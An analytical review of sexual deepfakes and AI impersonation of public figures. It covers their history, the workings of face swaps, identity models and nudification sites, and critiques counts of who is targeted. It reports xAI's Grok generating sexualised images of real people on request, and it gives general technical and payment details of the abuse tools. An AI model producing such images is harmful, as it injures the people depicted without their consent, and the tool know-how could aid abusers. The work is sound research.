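# Sexual deepfakes and AI impersonation of celebrities and other public figures

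## The terms, the history and three kinds of unfairness

Sexual deepfakes and AI impersonation are two ways of exploiting famous people with the same technology. In the first, someone uses generative AI to produce a nude or pornographic picture of an actor, singer, streamer or politician without their consent. In the second, a scammer uses a famous person's face or voice to advertise a fake investment, or poses as the celebrity and asks a fan for money. Most of the people in the sexual images are women. People faked celebrity nudes long before AI, but since 2017 software has automated most of the work, and the possible targets have widened from film stars to anyone with a photograph online.

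### What the words mean

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. The word combines "deep learning" and "fake" and began as the username of a Reddit member who posted pornographic face swaps in 2017. A sexual deepfake shows a real person nude or in a sexual scene without their consent. Researchers have not agreed on a name for it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses SNEACI, while *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses SNCEI and notes the lack of consensus.

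Sexual deepfakes are a form of image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or fake. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) traces the term "image-based sexual abuse" to scholars in the 2010s who wanted one name for both the "revenge porn" leaked by former partners and the crude Photoshop composites that circulated alongside it.

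A person's likeness is the face, body, voice or other features by which others recognise them. Scams and sexual deepfakes both use it without permission. A scam works only if somebody believes it, but a sexual deepfake can do harm even if nobody does. Mahr, following several philosophers, argues that the central wrong is making and circulating the sexual picture without consent. Her example is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whose opponents circulated a fabricated pornographic video of her in 2018. Few people thought it was real, but she still received rape threats. A "made with AI" label might therefore stop a scam but do very little to help the woman in a sexual image.

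The people harmed also differ. In a scam, the person who pays loses money, and the celebrity suffers a separate injury. A pornographic face swap harms both the person whose face is used and the performer whose body is shown, usually without the performer's consent. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts these performers among the people harmed but leaves them to future research.

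### Who counts as a celebrity

A public figure is a person known to many strangers through work, office or online following. There is no agreed minimum number. MrDeepFakes, for years the largest open site for sexual deepfakes, allowed only celebrities as targets. Han and colleagues report that its rules required more than 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch. Cui and colleagues count actors, singers, politicians and athletes as celebrities, along with influencers who have at least 10,000 followers on a single platform. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied a forum where a target must meet one of a list of "notoriety criteria". *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, and found the tag "Celebrity" on models of people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.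 Courts use tests other than follower counts. In American defamation law, for example, the test is whether someone has general fame or has stepped into a particular public controversy.

These lines differ so much partly because they serve different purposes. The MrDeepFakes rule permitted deepfakes of people on the premise that enough fame makes someone an acceptable target. Moderators barely enforced it, and Han and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,942 people they looked up fell far short of the threshold. Researchers use the line to separate images of celebrities from images of private people, so moving it changes their results. A streamer with 50,000 followers is a celebrity in the data of Cui and colleagues but a private person under the MrDeepFakes rule, so the shares of "ordinary" victims in different studies cannot be compared directly.

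Follower counts are also a poor measure of local fame. The people below the MrDeepFakes threshold included 38 Guatemalan newscasters who appeared in more than 300 videos and had little or no following on social media. Many Guatemalans presumably recognize them from television. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, calling the category "broad and dynamic" because some people are famous only within one community and fame comes and goes.

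### From trick photographs to chatbots

People forged nude pictures of prominent women long before they had computers. According to Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912*, newspapers reported in 1891 on a Chicago gang that sold fake nudes of society women, in 1905 on blackmailers who used "indecent trick photographs", and in 1936 on a blackmail plot against opera stars.

The web brought the trade a mass market. In April 1998 the actress Alyssa Milano was about to sue several online firms over nude pictures of her. Some were film stills, and others were fakes with her face pasted onto another body. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Melrose Place’ Star Hopes to Pull Plug on Sex Sites* reported that the owner of one site claimed to be taking more than $10,000 a month and said he had ignored her complaints while waiting for "something really serious". Dawn Wells, who had played Mary Ann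 in the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, learned of a cast picture in which someone had digitally undressed her character. Her lawyer's letter got it taken down, but she still did not believe that anyone could control the problem. A lawyer for Brad Pitt and Leonardo DiCaprio went to court to keep nude photographs of both men out of a magazine but left the online copies alone because there were too many to track.

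Some site operators replied that stars who undressed for films had courted the attention. A publicist for several actors doubted that anybody had lost work because of the pictures. Lawyers and agents worried more about stalkers. In 1998, people were already arguing about whether fame invites such images, how much they hurt a famous person, and whether a lawyer can do anything about them.

On Reddit, a forum called r/CelebFakes had collected Photoshop composites of this sort for years. In late 2017, the member calling himself "deepfakes" began posting videos there, made with a machine-learning program that fitted a celebrity's face onto a porn performer. Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* recounts that his admirers set up a new forum, r/deepfakes, and that by mid-January 2018 members had written an easy-to-use application that automated the process. The first targets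 were celebrities, but users almost immediately started sharing videos of private people, such as high school girlfriends, Vice reported in an article on the forum's culture.

Reddit banned r/deepfakes on 7 February 2018, after about two months, and closed r/CelebFakes at the same time. r/deepfakes then had nearly 90,000 subscribers according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), though Mahr puts the figure above 100,000. Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter had all announced their own bans in the previous week.

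MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the Reddit ban. In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) counted about 725 forum posts a month on the site between January 2020 and August 2021, less than a tenth of the traffic on r/deepfakes at its peak. The site then grew, and by November 2023 it held about 43,000 videos. It closed in early May 2025. The operators blamed a "critical service provider" for cutting them off and wrote that they would not relaunch, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sustained fall in activity on three other forums afterwards.

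By then the technique had also changed. A face swap needs an existing video, many pictures of the target and some patience from the operator. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022 for anyone to download, creates a new picture from a written description, and users can train it further on pictures of one person. This training produces an identity model, a small add-on file that lets the generator reproduce that person's face. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models for depicting real people, and report that 20 photographs can be enough to make one.

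Nudification tools need only one ordinary photograph of a person to make a fake nude. An early example, DeepNude, appeared in June 2019, and its makers withdrew it a few days later. By 2024 such tools had become an industry. In an article for the computing association USENIX, researchers who examined twenty nudification websites as of August 2024 describe affiliate schemes that pay commissions of up to 50% and ready-made connections for customers who want to open their own site.

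In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot, which answers users publicly on the social network X. Until then an abuser had to find a tool, make the picture and post it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) explains that a single request on X combined these steps, because Grok's answer is itself a public post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that users used Grok to generate millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks.

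### Three questions of fairness

Sexual deepfakes and AI impersonation can be unfair in three respects: who is targeted, how the same act harms people in different positions, and who obtains removal or redress. These need to be examined separately, because we can conclude little about one from evidence about another.

Unfairness in targeting can be measured by counting who is depicted, and the skew by sex is very large. Of 2,000 models for depicting real people that Hawkins and colleagues examined closely, 96% depicted women. The common explanation that famous women have many photographs online cannot account for a ratio of 24 to 1, because footballers and male film stars have plenty too. Mahr objects that explanations based on visibility or image supply leave out the social habit of treating women's bodies as available, and on this narrow point she seems right. The effect of fame is harder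 to judge, because it depends on whether one counts images or compares the risk to each person. Private people were the subjects of 56% of the sexual deepfakes on the 4chan message board that Cui and colleagues studied. The other 44% depicted about 2,700 celebrities, a far smaller group, so any one of those celebrities ran a much higher risk than any one private person.

The harm an image does depends on the position of the person in it. When the target is a star such as Scarlett Johansson or Taylor Swift, 404 Media reports, the abuse often comes from crowds of "fans" who work together in chat channels. The same article follows a much less famous woman whose single harasser posted degrading images of her across the internet and wrote to her directly, sometimes to insult her and sometimes to beg forgiveness. "I literally felt buried," she said. For a politician or a reporter, the image may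 be meant to drive her out of public life, which is how Mahr interprets the attack on Ayyub. A crowd of strangers does a different kind of damage from one persistent man who knows how to reach his target, so these cases should not be ranked by audience size alone. Fame affects which of the two a person is likely to face.

Redress covers anything that might happen afterwards, such as a platform deleting the image, a court awarding damages or the police finding the culprit. Cui and colleagues suggest that celebrities often have greater resources and support for responding. That is plausible, but their study measured images and requests, not what victims obtained. The evidence from 1998 is mixed. A lawyer's letter got the picture of Dawn Wells removed, but Pitt and DiCaprio had no practical remedy online despite their wealth, and many other celebrities decided that a lawyer was not worth the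 expense. Scams complicate the question further because the celebrity wants the advertisement removed, while the person who paid wants the money back.

Statistical bias is different from all of this. A model is statistically biased when its outputs or errors differ systematically between groups. For example, Hawkins and colleagues cite work by Hao and others showing that image generators sexualise pictures of apparent women more often than pictures of apparent men. Even if a generator lost that tendency entirely, its users could still use it almost exclusively to make sexual deepfakes of actresses.

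Sometimes, though, bias inside a model determines who can be targeted. DeepNude's makers had trained it only on women's bodies, so it could not produce a realistic nude of a man. Mahr sees this as a decision about whom the expected customers, mostly men, would want to undress. A simpler explanation is that they had more nude pictures of women available. Both could be true, because demand from men is a large part of why so many such pictures exist. Either way, balancing the training data would have removed the statistical bias but allowed the tool to target men too, without helping any woman.

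The tools researchers use to measure targeting can also introduce bias. Cui and colleagues used an AI system to decide whether each picture showed a celebrity. Their first version too often mistook ordinary people for famous ones, so they added a second check and reached 88% accuracy on 100 hand-labelled images. If such a system recognises Hollywood actors more reliably than Guatemalan newscasters, it will misclassify more of the newscasters as private people, and the count will understate how often public figures outside the English-speaking world are targeted.

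## How the images are made and why famous faces came first

In February 2020 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, said deepfakes often showed celebrities and government leaders because a fairly realistic face swap still took hundreds or thousands of pictures of the face, and they were the people with that many pictures. Six years later, many tools need only one picture. The number of pictures a technique needs explains a good deal about who could become a target at each stage, but very little about why most targets are women.

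### Face swaps

A face-swapping program contains a neural network, a computer system that learns patterns from examples. In the common design, one part of the network reduces any picture of a face to a short numerical description of its pose, expression and lighting. Another part rebuilds one person's face from that description. After training on many pictures of a celebrity and of a porn performer, the program can detect the performer's expression in each frame of a video and draw the celebrity's face with the same expression. A handful of portraits is not enough, because if the celebrity's pictures include no left profile, the program has little information for drawing one when the performer turns her head.

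GAO thought anyone with basic computer skills and a home computer could make a deepfake, but that a convincing one took more. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the early programs as requiring a lot of expertise and giving uneven results.

Hobbyists also shared the tedious work of collecting pictures. Timmerman and colleagues found forum members listing "facesets", which are collections of pictures of one person. Once one member had put together a set for a famous face, others didn't have to make their own. Politicians, business leaders, religious figures and news anchors made up 22.3% of the listings. News anchors probably suit the method especially well because television stations record them almost daily, facing the camera under even light. This may partly explain why the Guatemalan newscasters ended up on MrDeepFakes.

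The need for pictures never completely protected private people. Some early r/deepfakes videos were of high school girlfriends, and a woman with several hundred photographs on Facebook was about as easy to fake as a minor actress.

### Image generators and identity models

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion does not need an existing video. It is a diffusion model, built by adding random noise to captioned pictures and training a network to remove it, with the captions as clues. After enough pictures, the network can start from pure noise and remove it in steps to produce an image that fits a written description. The image is new, but the network can only draw on what it saw in training. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research organisation, points out that the huge web-scraped collections used to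 train such models include pornography and intimate images taken without consent. A general-purpose generator may therefore have learned what naked bodies look like before any abuser uses it.

Cui and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Stable Diffusion produced sexual images from simple requests but was less reliable at depicting named individuals. To depict a particular person more reliably, people add an identity model, usually made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

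A generator stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights, arranged in grids. Retraining all of them to reproduce one face would be slow and expensive. LoRA leaves the grids unchanged and trains a small correction to add on top. If *W* is the original grid, the adapted generator uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin grids multiplied together. A 1,000-by-1,000 grid holds a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, together they hold 16,000, or 1.6% as many. A correction that small would not be enough to produce faces from scratch, but the generator can already produce them, so the correction only has to capture what distinguishes this one.

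Hawkins and colleagues report that making an identity model takes about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They didn't train any models themselves, but took these figures from uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials. The 15 minutes is what one video advertised as possible, and some of the most popular models used around 200 photographs. The researchers also say a consumer laptop can handle the process, which seems optimistic because few laptops have that much graphics memory.

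But only the person who trains the identity model needs the photographs. Everyone else downloads the finished file, and Cui and colleagues report that a common version of Stable Diffusion runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

### One photograph

Image-editing tools change part of a real photograph. A nudification tool removes the clothed area and uses a generator to fill the gap with skin and anatomy that match the pose and lighting. The generator invents the body from pictures of other people, because the photograph contains no information about what is under the clothes, although the tools are advertised as revealing it. Image-to-video generators use the photograph as a reference frame and animate it. Most of the clips that Cui and colleagues collected lasted five to eight seconds.

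These tools don't have to be trained on the target because they take the face from the photograph. Video remains more expensive than still images. Cui and colleagues cite one commercial service where a clip costs about 17 times as much as a still, and they note that a common open video generator needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Still images require only a web browser. ISD recounts that for a few weeks from December 2025, people could also make them with just an X account, until xAI restricted Grok's editing feature in January.

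One portrait on an employer's website is now enough to make a sexual deepfake, so makers no longer need the thousands of pictures that celebrities have online. Fame still creates demand from strangers and an audience to share the images with. Thousands of people may want pictures of the same actress, but hardly anyone wants pictures of an accountant they don't know.

This difference matters most for identity models, because someone has to train each one, and that work is more worthwhile when more people use the model. Cui and colleagues argue that public recognition brings attention to the celebrity models that still circulate on 4chan, and that this attention encourages people to make more. A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no use for a model of an actress, but he can upload the colleague's photograph to a nudification site.

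### Models of real people on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues made the fullest survey of that library. They collected the public records of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. Four in five were LoRAs. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

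| Occupation of the subject | Models in the top 100 | Downloads | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television | 46 | 585,740 | 12,700 |
| Music | 25 | 427,616 | 17,100 |
| Adult sexual content | 14 | 184,266 | 13,200 |
| Internet personality | 13 | 144,416 | 11,100 |
| Mixed groups | 2 | 90,355 | 45,200 |

These 100 models, 0.3% of the total, account for nearly 10% of the downloads. The average model on the site had about 430 downloads. The most popular identity models are almost all of entertainers, and the occupations include no politicians or athletes. Facesets of politicians did regularly appear on the face-swap forums, where some people presumably wanted them for satire or deception.

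In a second part of the study, the researchers manually checked 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer generator, on Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger general site for sharing AI models. They found 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% of them women. On Civitai, the models of women received 98.4% of the downloads. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December 44% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were of real people.

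A small group did much of the uploading. One of the 2,804 uploaders contributed 975 celebrity models, while half contributed only one each. Tips totaled roughly $1,500 for the whole collection, or about four cents per model, so they can hardly have been the motive.

None of this measures how many sexual images people made with the models. A downloaded model may have produced a thousand or none, and the researchers chose not to generate any pictures for ethical reasons. The tags are a poor guide too, because Civitai's rules at the time gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). The site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but in practice it applied the rule only to the pictures on display and not to what a model could produce, so uploaders could comply by showing only clothed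 examples. Some uploaders were more open in their descriptions, and one told users that the training pictures were explicit and that the results would tend to be explicit too.

### Requests for payment and the "safe for work" label

Civitai also let users post "bounties" for models that did not yet exist. Users described what they wanted, uploaded example pictures and offered a reward in the site's currency. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that almost all the requests for celebrities and influencers were for women. At least one request was for a private person with no significant public presence online.

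Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, gathered 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. A language model sorted them by theme, and a human annotator checked each one it had marked as a deepfake, which left 323 requests for depictions of real people. Of the 321 requests where the researchers could assign the target a single gender, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person. Actors and actresses were by far the largest professional group.

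Ghosh and colleagues labeled only 24 of the 323 deepfake requests "not safe for work", and 266 of the 289 requests for women counted as safe. Some customers probably did want innocent portraits, but these figures may overstate how many, because a request counted as unsafe if Civitai had rated any of its example pictures as adult. The sorting rules also gave "deepfake" priority over sexual themes, so a request with clean pictures and suggestive wording would apparently still have counted as safe.

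Most requests on Civitai, 2,984 of the 4,847, were for LoRAs. Even if a LoRA is trained entirely on red-carpet photographs, the buyer can load it into a generator that specialises in pornography. The study does not follow the files after delivery, so anywhere from a few to nearly all of the 323 requests could have led to sexual deepfakes.

In one exchange, other users questioned the ethics of a request, and the man who posted it replied that the pictures showed his wife. Nobody could check this, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny her consent. Civitai put a notice on many of these request pages saying that only work-safe, non-commercial use was allowed and that the person depicted could ask for removal. It appeared on 86% of the safe-for-work deepfake requests but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones.

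### What Civitai changed

Civitai prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests remained on the site. In spring 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*, the company stopped users from earning money with real people's likenesses and made content depicting them harder to find. In May, it banned models depicting real people altogether. Its *Policy Update* (2025) covers celebrities, influencers and private individuals, and applies even to images rated suitable for children, which closes the gap that Hawkins and colleagues had described.

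The company told users that it needed the change to continue talks with payment partners. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media and academics had documented the models long before that, so the threat of losing card payments seems to have influenced the company more than the evidence of harm.

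A ban does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organised on Discord to save what they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face by July 2025. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter than Civitai's old one, since it prohibited content published without the consent of the people represented. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) records a brief spike in the sharing of such resources on 4chan in July and August and suggests that users may have moved there. That is weak evidence of displacement, much weaker than the copies on Hugging Face, because the spike came two months after the ban and did not last.

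### The undressing sites

Nudification sites sell the one-photograph method to people who don't want to run image models on their own computers. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) went through 20 of these sites page by page in July 2024, recording what each one advertised, charged and required of its users. They uploaded no photographs, so they could not assess how well the tools worked. Eighteen sites advertised automatic undressing, and nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene. Half mentioned in their terms of service that the user needed the subject's consent, but none verified it.

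An image cost $0.31 on average at the cheapest paid tier, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. A companion article, *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), puts the average at $0.64 and compares it with the $87.50 that makers on MrDeepFakes charged for a commissioned video. Comparing a still picture with a video somewhat overstates the fall in price, but nobody disputes that the price fell, and a customer who just wants a nude picture of someone may be as satisfied with the cheaper product. Eight sites generated a nude image for free, then blurred or watermarked it until the user paid.

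By spring 2026, ISD had found 181 sites, with about 40 million unique visitors a month. That figure appears to be a sum across the sites, so someone who visited five of them would be counted five times. Prices had stayed low, at about $0.10 to $0.50 an image after one to five free tries.

Operators find it harder to collect payment than to make the images. In the 2024 audit, 17 of the 20 sites took cryptocurrency, including five that took nothing else, while eight offered PayPal and seven took credit cards. Many sites in ISD's study displayed the names or logos of familiar payment companies, but its researchers examined 28 sites closely and found that card payments often passed through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which would make it hard for a bank to see what the customer had bought. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores.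 One large site recruited individuals to receive customers' money in their personal accounts and pass it on.

Nearly all of these businesses sell pictures of women. Nineteen of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues examined specialised in women's bodies, and 14 mentioned only "women" or "girls" in their text. One landing page showed celebrities in fabricated sex acts next to false news stories about them. The promotional language ISD recorded often referred to undressing "women", "girls", "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends". Sites can use famous faces to advertise a tool that customers then use on someone else.

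It is less certain whether the tools would work on men. Shultz writes in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that many nudification apps fail on pictures of men because of their training data. This was true of DeepNude in 2019, but neither audit tested whether current sites have the same limitation. ISD found an operator who promoted two similarly named sites through three X accounts, each aimed at a different gender or sexual orientation, so at least some sellers see a market beyond heterosexual men. Today's general-purpose generators were trained on many images of male bodies, so if a site still offers only women, the reason is more likely to be what its owners expect to sell than a technical limit.

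## Who is targeted: what the counts show and miss

Most of the numbers cited in writing about sexual deepfakes come from two reports by security companies. According to the first, 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic in 2019. According to the second, the share was 98% in 2023, and 99% of the people targeted were women. Academic researchers have since published counts with much clearer methods. These counts confirm that most targets are women, but they differ widely on how many are famous.

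### Where the 96% and 98% came from

The 2019 figure comes from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed deepfake detection software. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos in June and July of that year, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. Of these, 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, leaving 622 deepfakes of all other kinds.

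The team searched for pornographic and non-pornographic deepfakes differently. To find pornography, they followed links from deepfake forums and googled phrases such as "deepfake porn website", then counted what the sites held. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" returned too many videos that were only about deepfakes, so they counted only channels that published mostly or exclusively deepfakes. They would have missed a face swap on a general comedy channel. If they missed 5,000 such videos, the true pornographic share was about 71%. They also couldn't see private chats, where the deepfakes may have been mostly sexual, so their figure could be too high or too low.

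Ajder and colleagues identified targets by taking names from video titles on five large deepfake pornography sites and looking them up in Wikidata, a public database that covers well-known people. Everyone they identified was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. The high share of entertainers was close to inevitable, because a private woman has no Wikidata entry and so would presumably have been left out of the breakdown even if a title named her.

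The finding about the targets' sex is more reliable, because Wikidata lists many famous men, and men made up 61% of the subjects on the YouTube channels. "We didn't find a single deepfake pornographic video of a man," Ajder said in IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. The article connects this absence with the forums that linked to the sites, whose users might not have welcomed requests for videos of men. A search that started from those forums could easily have missed deepfakes of men made for a different audience.

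The 2023 figures come from Security Hero, an American company whose website, according to Euronews (2023), aims to protect people from online identity fraud. Its analysts counted 95,820 videos. The Star's *Rising tide of deepfake pornography targets K-pop stars* (2024) reports that they found these on the top ten deepfake pornography sites and on 85 channels on platforms such as YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. A sample built around ten pornography sites will be mostly pornographic, even if deepfakes elsewhere are not. The report's well-known figure of a 550% rise since 2019 comes from comparing its total with Deeptrace's, so a wider search would also appear as growth.

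Estimates of targets' nationality depend heavily on which sites are counted. According to The Star, 53% of the people in Security Hero's pornographic videos were South Korean singers and actresses. The Korea Times (2024) reports that one singer appeared in 1,595 videos. A few months later, Han and colleagues found that Koreans made up 11% of the people on MrDeepFakes, and that the most frequent targets appeared in 400 to 900 videos each. Only about 18% of the site's videos were in its "Korean" category, so counting videos instead of people doesn't explain the difference. Both counts could be accurate for the sites they covered, but neither percentage describes deepfakes in general.

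These old estimates are still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from academics around the world, repeats the 96% figure. Three members of the Northern Ireland Assembly quoted figures from the two company reports in a debate in January 2026, and FactCheckNI concluded that evidence supported them. Its main caveat was that the technology is changing quickly. The way the companies chose where to look seems a more serious problem, and it affected the estimates from the start.

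### Three better-documented counts

Han and colleagues collected the public records of MrDeepFakes in October and November 2023, without downloading any of the videos. The site held 42,986 videos, posted by 1,880 users and viewed more than 1.5 billion times in total. The median video had about 14,300 views. Over 90% of the records named the person depicted, and together they named 3,803 different people. The researchers investigated the 1,942 most frequent targets, who accounted for more than 95% of the videos, by hand, using news stories, websites and social media profiles to establish each person's gender, occupation, nationality and following.

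Cui and colleagues studied a 4chan board where people post photographs and ask strangers to make sexual images from them. They collected 80,366 posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026, too many to inspect by hand, so they filtered the images with several detectors. One kept only explicit images, another identified those generated by AI, and a third looked for real photographs in which AI had replaced just the clothing. This left 15,902 images. The researchers also checked 200 of the 8,203 videos, found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and counted all the videos, for a total of 24,105 items. The third detector is the weakest part of this procedure because its perfect test score comes from only 42 pictures. It contributed 2,363 images to the total.

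For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou gathered about two million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexual deepfakes. One researcher reviewed all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person pictured and may have consented. Without these cases, the share is 2.94%.

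All of this happened after X restricted Grok's image editing in January, so the sample covers only what continued under the new rules, not the earlier wave.

The three studies counted different kinds of images. MrDeepFakes hosted pornographic videos, and the 4chan items are explicit pictures and short clips. The Grok cases include milder edits, such as replacing someone's clothes with a bikini or a transparent dress. Users asked for more revealing clothing or more exposed skin in 60% of the Grok cases, and for clothing to be removed or nudity increased in 42%, with some asking for both. Someone who would never commission a pornographic video might ask for one of the milder edits, so the targets could differ for that reason alone.

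### Women and men

On MrDeepFakes, 95.3% of the investigated targets were women. Of the videos, 91% depicted women or LGBTQIA+ people. The share of videos is probably lower because some named nobody, and the researchers did not count people of unknown gender in either group.

The 4chan figure on targets' sex comes from the identity models shared on the board, not the 24,105 images. Among 1,451 models that their makers described as explicit, Cui and colleagues found 864 trained to reproduce a particular person, and 98.6% of those depicted female celebrities. The identity models covered 492 people. *It Takes a Forum* has similar evidence from another 4chan board, where people shared 156 identity models of 141 female celebrities between June and November 2025. Someone has to decide that a model is worth training, so these numbers mainly reflect the tastes of a technically skilled minority.

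The split was less extreme for Grok, with 80.9% of targets presenting as feminine and 19.1% as masculine. Misclassification is unlikely to explain the difference, because the AI model that labelled the targets agreed with human judges on 99.5% of the cases the judges checked.

Mockery may be part of the explanation. The people users named most often included the owner of X and political leaders from the United States, Saudi Arabia, Israel and North Korea. One user asked Grok to put a male politician in a bunny costume, which looks more like ridicule than desire. Fontana and colleagues did not sort the cases by motive, so it is unclear how much of the 19% mockery explains. Grok's users are also a broader group than the visitors to a pornography site made largely for straight men. Some Grok users want sexual pictures of men, and Grok was already in an app they used.

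Deepfakes of men were scarcer on MrDeepFakes, and several buyers said they would pay more for them because the forum had fewer collections of men's faces and less information about which performers' bodies matched them. Years of work on deepfakes of women had made new ones easier and cheaper to produce. Even if demand for deepfakes of men had risen suddenly, it would have taken time to produce as many as there were of women.

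### How famous the targets are

The people depicted on MrDeepFakes were overwhelmingly entertainers. Of those Han and colleagues investigated, 58% were actors, 30% musicians, 17% models and 12% online content creators, with many in more than one group. Only 43 (2.2%) were political figures.

The 271 people who fell far below the site's fame threshold made up 14% of the total. The researchers found no online presence for 29 of them and no social media account with the required following for the other 242. Han and colleagues think 14% is probably an underestimate because they looked only at the most frequently targeted half. They add that it could also be too high, because some women may have deleted their accounts after discovering the videos.

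Falling below the threshold also doesn't make someone a private person, as the Guatemalan newscasters illustrate. The clearest cases of private targets come from the site's request forum. In eight of the 263 paid requests that Han and colleagues read closely, the buyer said the target was not a celebrity. One buyer wanted a video of a girl he liked, and another wanted a video of his partner. The second later posted a satisfied review, so someone apparently made the video.

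On 4chan, 55.8% of the items showed people whom the software did not recognise as celebrities. The share was 60.3% for videos and 53.5% for images. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to tools that can animate a single photograph, which is often all a user has of someone he knows.

But the software had an error rate of about 12%. If all its mistakes ran in one direction, the true share of private people could be as low as about 44% or as high as about 68%. There is reason to expect more mistakes that count public figures as private people, because the software used the setting of each photograph as well as the face. This relied on the assumption that celebrities appear in professional, well-lit pictures and ordinary people in front of messy backgrounds. An influencer who films herself in her bedroom could easily be classed as a private person.

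The requests provide firmer evidence. Of 16,876 requests for sexual images, 12,615 (74.8%) concerned private people, a majority that an error rate of 12% could not overturn. Users fulfilled about a quarter of the celebrity requests that the researchers could track and a slightly smaller share of the others. Private people therefore make up a larger share of the requests on this board than of the images posted there, perhaps because some users make celebrity images without being asked.

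Fontana and colleagues divided the targets on Grok into six groups.

| Public role | Target entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content creators | 458 | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 436 | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 414 | 22.7% |
| Other | 304 | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 113 | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 97 | 5.3% |

This table is less precise than it looks. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 entries, the AI model had assigned the right role only 52% of the time. The two also disagreed with each other quite often before discussing the cases. It is hard to tell from a picture and an X profile alone whether a woman in a swimsuit earns money from her posts.

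Most of the model's mistakes involved private individuals, content creators and "other", so the combined share of those groups, about 65% of the entries, is safer to use than their separate shares. Celebrities and politicians make up 29%. The researchers call their figure of 22.7% for private individuals conservative because the model probably put some private people in other groups. But it probably also counted some content creators as private individuals, and the published error rate doesn't show which mistake was more common.

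How we define a public figure matters as much as the errors. According to the table, fewer than a third of the people targeted through Grok were celebrities like film stars or heads of state, but about 60% were public figures if every content creator counts as one.

### A few faces get most of the attention

Percentages like these also hide large differences among celebrities. The 4chan data contain about 10,660 items showing 2,700 celebrities, or roughly four each. But Cui and colleagues report that the ten most targeted people account for 15.71% of those items, or roughly 170 each, and the top fifty for 38.35%.

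| Celebrities, by how often they appear | People | Items | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 10 | 1,675 | 167 |
| Next forty | 40 | 2,413 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 2,650 | 6,572 | 2.5 |
| All | 2,700 | 10,660 | 4 |

The data cover 41 days, so each person in the top ten appeared in about four new posts a day on a single message board. Some of these were probably reposts, since the researchers found images of one celebrity in 38 threads. The other 2,650 people appeared in an average of two or three items each over the same period, and many may never have known about them.

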